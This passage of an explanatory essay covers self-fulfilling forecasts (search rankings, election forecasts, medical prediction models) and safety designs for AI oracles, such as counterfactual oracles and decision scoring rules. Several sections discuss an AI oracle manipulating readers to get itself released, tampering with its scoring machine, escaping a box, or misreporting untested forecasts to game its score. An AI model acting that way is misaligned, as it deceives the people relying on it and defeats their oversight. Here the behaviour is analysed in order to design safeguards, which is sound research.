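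Google's top result received 43% of clicks when it stayed in first place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Its share fell by 27 percentage points when it was swapped with the third. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so each of these rankings would have looked roughly right to anyone judging it by the clicks that followed. Google's ranking did contain information, because its top result attracted more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

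The researchers contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample doesn't represent all users. But the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place move among British users in its 2017 antitrust decision against Google. The experiment also tested only mild changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the effect of any single action is a lower bound on a platform's power, because the platform could choose a stronger one. On pages with a shopping box, which accounted for 3.2% of clicks, a one-place demotion combined with boxes and adverts reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

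The slope is an absolute quantity, so relative effects like this can be misleading. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier, non-randomised study of search adverts to calculate that the top slot gets 21% more clicks than the second. People rarely click on adverts, so the difference is only about half a click per 100 displays. The demotion in the browser experiment reduced clicks by 19 per 100 searches, about forty times as much.

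### Elections

An election forecast changes the result only if readers change their view of the race, some of them then act differently, and those actions don't cancel out between the two sides. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran one experiment on beliefs and another on actions.

In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw the candidate's projected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and some saw both. Although a projected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning, people who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%.

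Readers didn't fully accept the forecast. After seeing 87%, they put the candidate's chance at 69.9% on average. If a forecast of 50% would have left them at 50%, their estimate rose by a little over half a point for each point the forecast was above 50%.

About 93% of the survey respondents said they would vote, whichever version they saw. They gave up nothing by saying so, so Westwood and colleagues also built a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and randomly assigned them to teams for five rounds. A player could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning, and then gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both set at random.

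When the displayed chance of winning was 20 points from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points from even, it fell by 6.9 percentage points. The displayed vote share had no detectable effect.

A fall in turnout changes who wins only if it is larger on one side, and in the game the fall did not differ detectably between players whose team was ahead and those whose team was behind. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts could still have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the sites that published them had left-leaning audiences, which is possible but was not tested in the game.

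In a rough calculation, the effect of a forecast depends heavily on who responds to it. Suppose that 51% of the electorate supports a candidate, that 60% of each side would normally vote, and that the forecast of her winning rises from 50% to 70%. If both sides' turnout falls equally, she still gets 51% of the vote and the slope is zero. If all her supporters react as the players did and her opponent's don't react at all, her share falls to 49.5%. Under the survey's conversion between vote share and chance of winning, her chance drops by 13 points, which is a slope of about −0.65. If only a tenth of her supporters see the forecast and react, the slope is about −0.06.

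The negative sign means that the forecast is self-defeating. The example with a slope of 0.3 assumed that more of a candidate's supporters vote when she is ahead, and this experiment does not support that assumption.

Natural experiments have found effects in the same direction as the game. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of a French voting reform, which found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower in overseas territories that voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than forecasts do, so a forecast would probably reduce turnout by less.

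On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of taking the House of Representatives because of an error in how its model handled partial counts. Odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The mistaken forecast seems to have changed other people's estimates, although some traders may have misread the same counts independently.

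Reactions to forecasts of a real race are more mixed. For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a live forecasting site for the 2022 US governor elections and randomly assigned 1,327 people in 15 states to see one of four charts of the same forecast. The largest reported difference in intention to vote between any two chart groups was 0.78 points on a seven-point scale. Everyone whose intention to vote was measured had seen a forecast, so the study can't show whether forecasts raise or lower that intention overall.

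The participants' written comments suggest why the overall effect might be small. In 302 of the 1,059 responses from before the election, participants said they would vote regardless or decide on other grounds. Participants gave seeing their candidate ahead as a reason to stay at home in 100 responses and as a reason to vote in 74. They gave seeing their candidate behind as a reason to stay at home in 61 and as a reason to vote in 92. People may not vote as their comments suggest, and this sample was unusually active in politics, but influences in opposite directions could easily leave a slope near zero.

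### Medicine

A medical prediction can affect a patient much more directly, because a doctor may use it to decide on treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that has always given radiotherapy to all its patients with terminal cancer, but now wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital trains a model on its records to predict which patients will survive for six months, and then treats only those predicted to live that long.

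The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping. The example is hypothetical and has no figures, but the following numbers fit its assumptions.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors per 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
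| Survivors per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, with two equal groups, AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the good prediction and the share of deaths that had the bad one. Before the change, both shares are 60%. Afterwards they are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so AUC rises from 60% to 71% even though 20 more patients have died.

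The general result covers two groups of patients at a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only those whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. If the mix of patients stays the same and the treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, AUC can't fall after deployment. The new policy treats the group that already had the higher probability. If the hospital used to treat no one, that group gains the treatment, which can't lower its probability. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the other group loses the treatment, which can't raise its probability, so the gap between the groups can't shrink under either earlier policy.

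Deploying a model is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefited or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions, so deploying it is harmful and its AUC rises. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's. A hospital that monitored only AUC might then abandon a model that was saving lives.

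Calibration is a better check here than AUC. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived, so comparing the two figures would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment either didn't change or made no difference. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed nobody's outcome.

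That theorem applies to a model that is never retrained. If the hospital retrains its model on the new data, the new model will correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Nobody treats these patients any more, so the new data contain no sign that treatment would have helped them. The prediction now leads to the outcome it predicts, so it will keep passing routine accuracy checks.

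In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin contrast self-fulfilling predictions of high risk, which give no warning that they are wrong, with predictions whose errors become obvious when people act on them. A model built on Pittsburgh hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, but those patients had done well because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to send such patients home, more of them would have died, and the model's error would have been obvious.

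The radiotherapy example also shows that a slope can be a poor summary of influence. If the hospital's threshold is 50%, a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 20% chance of survival at any prediction up to 50% and a 40% chance above it. An experimenter who raised predictions from 30% to 35% would find no influence, but raising them from 48% to 52% would double the patient's chance of survival.

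Neither the proof nor the simulations measure how often this happens to real patients. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and then compare how their patients fare. Comparing patients before and after deployment could confuse the model's effect with other changes in care. Such trials matter because a medical prediction can help prevent the outcome it predicts or help cause it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a high predicted risk of readmission, which can lead a hospital to arrange the follow-up care that prevents it. A high predicted risk of death can instead lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The review notes that practitioners lack a straightforward way to judge how strong such effects are in a given case.

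### Predictions that return as training data

A prediction about AI can also influence an AI trained on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They varied how much of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, discussed AI systems behaving well or badly.

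Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave in misaligned ways noticeably more often, while adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but persisted after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's conduct.

This is good evidence for one step in the feedback loop, because Tice and colleagues controlled the training text and compared the resulting models. If people write that AI systems will deceive their users, and developers train on that text, the next systems may be somewhat more likely to deceive users. The result also makes it more plausible that a forecaster could pick up a description of itself from its training data and make it true, as in Bunthut's paper-clip example.

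But the text in the experiment was discourse about AI, not a forecaster's own output. The researchers also chose how much of it to include, whereas a forecaster's published answers might be a tiny part of a real training set. The experiment doesn't give an influence slope either, because it varied the amount of text and not a stated probability. A closer test would train some models on forecasts that gave a behaviour a 10% chance and matched models on forecasts that gave it a 90% chance, then count how often each model showed the behaviour.

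### What slope the evidence supports

| Evidence | What varied | What changed | Slope it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Order of search results | Action: clicks fell from 43% to 24% | 0.19, if first place counts as a forecast of 1 and second place as 0 |
| Westwood and colleagues, survey | Form and size of the projection | Belief about the race | Roughly 0.5 for belief, none for the result |
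| Westwood and colleagues, game | Displayed chance of winning | Action: paying to vote | Between 0 and −0.65 for the result, depending on who reacts |
| Yang and colleagues | Type of chart | Stated intention to vote | None |
| van Amsterdam and colleagues | Treatment rule, in theory and simulation | Outcome: survival in the example | None measured; a jump as large as the treatment's effect |
| Tice and colleagues | Amount of text about AI | Behaviour of the trained model | None |

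Only the search experiment measured the event being forecast, since a click is both the user's action and the outcome. But its slope depends on an arbitrary way of turning a ranking into a probability. The election slopes are based on a game with small stakes and on assumptions about who reads forecasts.

All of these effects can occur without a model that intends them. The browser extension shuffled results at random, the researchers drew the odds in the voting game at random, and the hospital's model was only trained on old records.

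The range of slopes from the voting game leaves the reward for steering uncertain. Suppose 70% is the self-consistent forecast for a candidate. With a slope of −0.06, the forecast with the best quadratic score is 69%, which is off by about one point and raises the score by only 0.0003. With a slope of −0.65, the highest-scoring forecast is 64%, her true chance is 74%, and the gain is about 0.015, nearly as much as in the example with a slope of 0.3. The existing election experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth.

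A better estimate would require showing large groups of voters different forecasts of the same real elections. Yang and colleagues considered a mild version for future studies, in which half the participants would see a forecast near 50% shifted to the other side of 50%. They asked whether this would be ethical but did not answer. An experiment large enough to measure accurately how much forecasts move an election's result might also be large enough to change who won.

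## Forecasting the world in which nobody reads the forecast

A developer who doesn't know how strongly a forecast moves an event can still stop rewarding the forecaster for moving it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an AI only on answers that nobody reads. They called the design a counterfactual oracle, because it forecasts what would happen if its answer stayed unread, although people usually do read it. (Their paper also has a second design, which limits an oracle to a short list of answers.)

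### Scoring only the hidden answers

Someone asks the oracle about a quantity that an automated system can look up later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle answers, and a random draw then decides whether people will read the answer. With a small probability, say 1%, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real figure and scores the answer against it. In the other 99% of cases, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer.

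The oracle has to answer before the draw, so its best policy is to give the answer that would score highest if hidden. Under squared error, the expected reward for an answer o is

h × [−(o − m)² − V],

where h is the probability of hiding the answer, and m and V are the mean and variance of the quantity when nobody reads it. Answers that people read add nothing to this sum, because their reward is always zero. An unread answer can't change m or V, so the reward is highest when o = m. Any other strictly proper score for a mean gives the same result. V is the unpredictability term that a forecaster could otherwise reduce by steering.

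Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 20% chance of a run if no forecast appears. An AI scored on its printed forecasts would print 100%. Under this scheme, when the forecast is hidden, an answer of 100% has an expected quadratic score of −0.60 and an answer of 20% has an expected score of 0.68, so the AI answers 20%. If the newspaper prints that forecast, the chance of a run falls to 15.8%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible output would lead its users to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that output, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the message, and a message nobody reads can't lead to its release. This works only if the oracle maximises its reward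 on the current question alone. If it also maximised its reward on later questions, it could use the 99% of answers that people read to make those questions easier.

### Twenty-six companies

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast is hidden, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned with the forecast hidden, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learns only from cases in which the forecast was hidden.

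| Unread profit | Network's forecast after training | Profit once the forecast is public | Self-consistent public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 15 | 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The public forecast that would come true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

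The network's squared error went to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Once the network has learned what each company's profit would be if nobody read the forecast, the profit after publication is always 30% higher than the forecast. The squared error averaged over the 26 companies is then about 19, so a typical forecast is too low by a little over 4. More training can't reduce this error, because the network already correctly predicts the profits that occur when nobody reads the forecasts.

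The experiment confirms the arithmetic but is a weak test of safety. The network had to learn 26 fixed numbers and had no way to model its readers, so it could not have steered them under any scoring scheme.

### Supervised learning on unread cases

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The examples are the hidden cases, and the answers are the outcomes that followed. The model never stops learning from hidden cases, but it learns nothing from the read cases, which are ordinary use.

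As with training on an archive, the model's outputs can't have affected the outcomes it learns from, but here the data don't go out of date. Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed the same arrangement under the name "counterfactual oversight". Any case may be drawn for training, and the draw takes place after the model has answered. If the model can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people rely on.

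The guarantee covers typical behaviour better than rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one disastrous answer in 100,000. With 1% of answers hidden, there is a 99% chance that people read that answer before training can correct it. If a model had somehow acquired a goal of its own, an answer written to manipulate readers would also reach them 99 times out of 100. Dai lists this as an open problem, because training may not produce a model whose only goal is to predict the current case well. Dai also warns that a model might perform very badly while still adjusting to a change in the world.

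*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the design to a system that predicts the next item in a series of observations rather than seeking reward. Whenever the system's prediction is hidden, a special marker appears in the series. The system always predicts as though that marker had just appeared, so it forecasts what follows an unread prediction.

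### Hiding the answer only inside the model's planning

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) removes the need to hide any real answers. The oracle learns a model of the real world, then makes an altered copy of that model in which people see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers. It finds the answer that would be the most accurate forecast in the altered world and displays it in the real one. Since answers have no effect in the altered world, the oracle can't make its forecast more accurate there by choosing an answer that influences people.

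Users then receive every answer, but the oracle has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen, which they never see. Holtman points out this difficulty and describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random hiding as a form of exploration that solves it. In the company example, an oracle without this exploration could learn from records of published forecasts that each extra unit of forecast adds 0.6 to the profit. Extending that line to a forecast of zero gives a profit of 4.2, but the company would earn 6 with no forecast at all. The estimate is too low because it includes investors' reaction to the bad news of a zero forecast.

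Holtman suggests a partial substitute for actually hiding forecasts. Sometimes people will have received answers to unrelated questions, from which they learned as little about this company as they would from a blank screen. Records from those times show what the company earns without a forecast, provided that the other answers really were uninformative. A forecast for a competitor, for example, might reveal something about the company.

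*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the project behind Bengio and colleagues' predictor, also puts the assumption into the question, by having users ask how likely an event is if the system's output is immediately deleted. The paper warns that if this premise contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden process could then choose any answer. Hiding a few real answers also prevents this, because the premise is then sometimes true. The paper's own safeguard is a second copy of the system, which estimates whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm but cannot change that answer.

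### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question know they will see the reply, so a forecast that assumes they won't "describes the wrong world". In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. The chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. If it reports 40%, the founder and her investors lose some confidence and the chance falls to about 31%, so the reported figure is no longer accurate once they have read it.

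Armstrong had already conceded much of this in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. He wrote that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers, because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". But he argued that it is at least easy to interpret, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, whereas a self-consistent forecast could be almost anything unless the reader already understands how people will react.

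How much Heitzig's objection matters depends on what the reader needs the forecast for. An investor deciding what to pay for shares in the company above needs to know that it will earn 7.8, so a forecast of 6 is misleading. A manager deciding whether the company needs help may find the 6 more useful, because that is what the company would earn if nobody acted on the forecast. In either case, the publisher has to label the number clearly, because most readers will assume that a forecast describes what will actually happen.

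Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's ordinary forecast with its counterfactual one to see how manipulative the ordinary forecast might be. For the company, the gap is 10.5 − 6 = 4.5. But the gap can be zero even when some forecasts would be harmful. If the newspaper's bank had a 10% chance of a run with no forecast, both forecasts could be 10%, even though printing 90% would make a run 90% likely.

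Bengio and colleagues have since moved closer to Heitzig's position, because their predictor now takes the effects of publication into account. Their guardrail still judges the risk of an answer relative to giving no answer. Heitzig also accepts that forecasts influence events, and proposes a fixed rule for reporting a set of probabilities that takes this influence into account.

### When people still read other oracles

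Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't produce a world without forecasts if people can get one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden. Suppose users did this for the company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast, and each oracle's answer had a 1% chance of being hidden. The second oracle would answer 6, people would nearly always read it, and the company would then earn 7.8. The first oracle forecasts the profit when its own answer is hidden, so it would answer about 7.78. Holtman's version has the same problem if the people in the imagined world consult another oracle when they see a blank screen.

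The problem is worse when separate organisations run their own oracles, because none of them can forbid the others to publish. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that each oracle would then learn from cases that the others had influenced. Suppose two firms forecast the company's profit, each hides 1% of its answers independently, and one public forecast has as much effect as two. When either firm hides its forecast o, the other's is almost always public. If both oracles give the same forecast, it has to satisfy

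o = 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. Both firms follow the procedure exactly, yet both end up almost at the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 instead of at 6.

The commenter expected such oracles to end up making manipulative predictions. This example supports a weaker conclusion, since neither oracle gains by moving the profit and the forecast they reach is nearly accurate. The result is more worrying when several forecasts are self-consistent. If two newspapers both print 90% for the bank, then whenever one hides its forecast, the other's forecast still causes the panic, so 90% seems to have been right even when hidden.

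The firms could solve this by using a shared random draw that hides all their forecasts at once. Both oracles would then answer 6. The firms could also keep two independent draws and learn only from cases that both happen to hide, but only one case in 10,000 would qualify. A shared draw requires competitors to cooperate, and a firm that kept publishing while the others were silent would have the market's attention to itself.

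### Long questions need long silences

A hidden forecast has to stay hidden until the outcome is known. This is a minor inconvenience for a question about next week, but if the question is about profits in five years, nobody can read the forecast or ask another oracle for a replacement until the five years have passed.

One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed a question that shows why hiding the answer matters. The users promise that if the oracle's answer is hidden, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. Usually the answer is not hidden, so the users can read the predicted message before the week's events happen.

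But if the users can consult other oracles during that week, their message can include predictions of messages from the following week, which can include predictions from the week after that. The entrant worried that a hostile AI arising years later, in the world where the first answer stayed hidden, could influence people in the present by planting text in this chain. To prevent long chains, participants in the discussion came up with a rule that people stop using oracles for N days whenever an answer to an N-day question is hidden. Insurance could compensate customers for the interruption.

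The rule causes more downtime as questions look further ahead. Suppose an organisation asks one question a day and hides 1% of the answers. If its questions look 30 days ahead, it works for about 100 days on average and then stops for 30, losing nearly a quarter of its time. If they look a year ahead, it is stopped for almost four fifths of the time. Hiding only 0.1% of the answers reduces that to about 27%, but the oracle then gets only one scored answer every 3.7 years. Even with perfect compliance, the rule doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises within the N days and writes the message itself.

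### Tampering with the score

The derivation assumes that the hidden answer affects nothing except its own score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in reply to Dai that a physical machine computes that score, and a capable oracle might interfere with the machine. The developers would then rely on the grading system being very hard to hack, much as they would rely on a box being secure.

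Dai replied that the machine would only need to store the answer, record the outcome independently and calculate the distance between the two, which would leave much less to exploit than a human judge would. Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't push a model towards tampering. But Dai came to think the problem was harder than that. A model that minimises the real distance between answer and outcome behaves exactly like one that minimises the number the machine computes, until an opportunity to tamper arises. Even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the outcome, if it escaped its box. Developers would need a model that treats the outcome as beyond its control even when it isn't, and random hiding alone doesn't guarantee such a model.

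Outsiders can also tamper with the score. For example, an oracle scored on the sensor behind the Paris temperature bets would learn to forecast the tampering. Dai describes a more extreme case, in which the oracle predicts that a hostile government or AI will take control of its scoring data, so it gives answers that suit that future controller.

### Warnings and other suitable questions

The method is best suited to warnings that people hope to prove wrong. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah, whose warning saved a city by leading its inhabitants to repent. Holtman argues that risk forecasts should be self-negating in this way.

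Suppose a dam has a 40% chance of failing if nobody issues a warning, and engineers do more repairs the higher the published risk, so that publishing a forecast of p reduces the chance to 0.4 − 0.95p. The counterfactual forecast is 40%, and publishing it cuts the risk to 2%. The self-consistent forecast is about 20.5%, which prompts just enough repair work to leave the risk at 20.5%. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would publish the self-consistent one, leaving the dam about ten times as likely to fail as if it had published 40%.

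The scoring also removes a penalty that human forecasters face. Levmore describes the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that the likely response to warnings can discourage politicians from taking precautions against the disasters they predict. Someone whose warning prevents a disaster may seem to have raised a false alarm. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for a published warning whether or not the disaster happens, so it has no reason to tone the warning down.

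Actually hiding warnings would allow preventable dam failures. Among 1,000 such dams, the system would hide about ten warnings, and about four of those ten dams would fail. Nearly all four would have survived if the engineers had seen the forecast. An operator could exempt dangerous cases from hiding, but the oracle would then never learn from the kind of case where its warnings matter most. Holtman's version avoids this choice but provides less reliable knowledge about what happens without a warning.

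The method also works for questions about what people would achieve without the oracle's help. Another contest entry asks the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over a future period, assuming that nobody sees the prediction. The automated system would score the answer by its similarity to the posts people later rated highest. Readers would get the research early, and the assumption would not make the answer less useful to them, because they want the research people would produce without the oracle.

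Questions about untested actions require someone to arrange a test in advance. An oracle can usefully say whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden, since otherwise there is no outcome to score. Armstrong proposes something similar for choosing among a million research projects. If the answer is hidden, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and compares their results. The oracle names the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. This gives the oracle the right incentive, but if 1% of answers are hidden, the chance that the funder ever tests a particular team is about two in 100 million per question. The oracle would have to judge nearly every team from evidence about other teams.

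## Forecasts for each possible action, with competing forecasters

A counterfactual forecast assumes that nobody reads it. A conditional forecast instead lets the reader specify an action, and gives the probability of an outcome if the reader takes it. The dam's engineers could ask how likely the dam is to fail if they do no extra repairs (40%), and how likely if they do the repairs that a 40% warning would prompt (2%). Both forecasts stay correct after the engineers read them, because a forecast can affect the dam only through the repairs, which each question already specifies.

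Hudson uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk with ordinary care and a 20% risk with extra care. As with the regulator that rescues banks at a threshold, no single forecast can be right, and a model that the unit keeps retraining alternates between forecasting 90% and 20%. A model that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care, and nine in ten of these patients would die. A pair of conditional forecasts, 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care, would be right, and the unit could use them to decide which care to give.

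### A false forecast that nobody tests

The unit can give a patient only one kind of care, so it can check only one of the two forecasts. Under the quadratic score, an accurate forecast of 90% scores 0.82 on average and an accurate forecast of 20% scores 0.68. The forecaster therefore does better if the unit sticks to ordinary care, and it can ensure this by reporting a 90% risk of death under ordinary care and 95% under extra care. The unit then gives ordinary care and 90% of the patients die, so the forecaster's record is perfect and nobody finds out that the 95% was false.

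Conditional forecasts thus remove the forecaster's influence over what follows an action, but they give it influence over which action the reader takes. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this with two actions and the logarithmic score. Action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, and the reader takes whichever action has the better forecast. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the reader takes action 1 and the expected score is

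0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If it reports 0.2 for action 1 and the honest 0.25 for action 2, the reader takes action 2 and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The misreport halves the reader's chance of a good outcome and raises the forecaster's score. Exaggerating the worse action's chances would not have raised the score. If the forecaster honestly reported 0.5 for the better action, it would have to report about 0.51 for action 2 to get it chosen. The reader would then test that figure by taking action 2, and the expected score would be −0.703. Understating the better action's chances raises the score because the reader never takes that action, so the false forecast is never tested.

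Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score avoids this problem when a single forecaster advises a reader who always takes the action with the best forecast. A score is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change it, so whoever sets the score doesn't have to decide which outcomes are good. For yes-or-no outcomes, their own example shows why. Under any symmetric proper score, accurate forecasts score higher the farther they are from 50%, so an honest 25% always scores higher than an honest 50%.

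### Markets that choose

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations make decisions with a set of prediction markets, one for each possible action. The organisation picks the action with the best price, settles that action's market and cancels the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses two such markets to decide which of two developers to hire. The market prices imply that developer A has a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader knows the correct figures are 70% and 80%.

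The market pays traders for improving its forecasts. If the trader honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager hires B, cancels A's market, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader collects the reward for correcting A's price. The trader loses nothing on the false price for B, because the manager cancels B's market.

This trader wants the manager to hire whichever developer it knows more about than the market does, even if that developer is worse. It gains nothing from predictability. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation and still describes market-driven decisions as a hard problem in general.

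### Taking bad actions on purpose

Chen and colleagues found a payment that makes honesty the best policy, provided that the reader sometimes takes every action, including the ones that look bad. The reader chooses by lottery and divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the lottery gave to the action it picked. If action a has probability d and its forecast has an expected score of s, that action contributes

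d × (s / d) = s

to the forecaster's expected payment. The probability cancels, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest reports earn −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 in total, whatever the lottery. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers the total to −1.479.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery has to include every action. If the reader never takes some action and two forecasters disagree only about that action, both will expect the same payment from any given report. No payment rule could then make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief.

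The reader can make the bad actions rare, but this increases the payments. If an action has a 1% chance, its score is multiplied by 100 when the lottery picks it. If the reader has a budget of $1,000 and the largest payment before this multiplication is $10, every action needs a probability of at least 1%. With 50 actions, the reader can take the best one at most 51% of the time. With more than 100 actions, no lottery fits the budget.

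Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible". In the intensive care unit, keeping such a promise by withholding extra care from 1% of 10,000 patients of the type described would cause about 70 additional deaths. Hudson adds that the reader has to know the exact probabilities, and that an AI would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from actions that almost never happen.

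### Paying the forecaster out of the reader's results

The reader can instead ask for a recommendation. In the journal version of their work on decision markets, Chen and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, a reader can get a single expert to recommend the action she most prefers. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) describes the payments that achieve this when the reader wants to maximise expected utility. In effect, she sells the expert shares in her project, and each share pays $1 for every unit of utility she ends up with.

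Suppose a good outcome has a utility of 1 and a bad one 0, and the reader offers an expert 100 shares that each pay the outcome's utility in dollars. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. If the expert recommends action 1, it expects each share to pay 50 cents, so it buys 50 shares for an expected profit of about $12. If it recommends action 2, it expects each share to pay 25 cents, and its expected profit falls to $3. The expert therefore recommends action 1, and the number of shares it buys reveals that action's expected utility.

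This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the payment treats good and bad outcomes differently. However, this solution can elicit little else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the reader can strictly reward an honest forecast of the recommended action's expected utility, but not of its variance or of the probability of a particular outcome. Rewarding accuracy on those would tempt the expert to recommend an action whose outcome is easy to predict. With several experts, the reader must also stop them from betting against the project, since an expert who profits from its failure has a reason to give bad advice.

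Hudson objects that someone has to specify the reader's utility, which is often difficult. The reader could avoid specifying it in advance by rating the result afterwards, but an AI rewarded according to that rating gains by influencing the rating, whether or not the result is good.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal keeps the symmetric score and adds one or more competing forecasters. Each forecaster reports the probability of the event under every possible action, and the reader takes one action. Each forecaster then receives its score for that action minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, whatever one gains the other loses.

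The reader also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In the main version, she judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it. Suppose forecasters X and Y both know the true probabilities in Othman and Sandholm's example, and both report 0.25 for action 2.

| X's report for action 1 | Y's report for action 1 | Action taken | X's ordinary score | X's relative score | Y's relative score |
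|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.916 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.562 | 0 | 0 |

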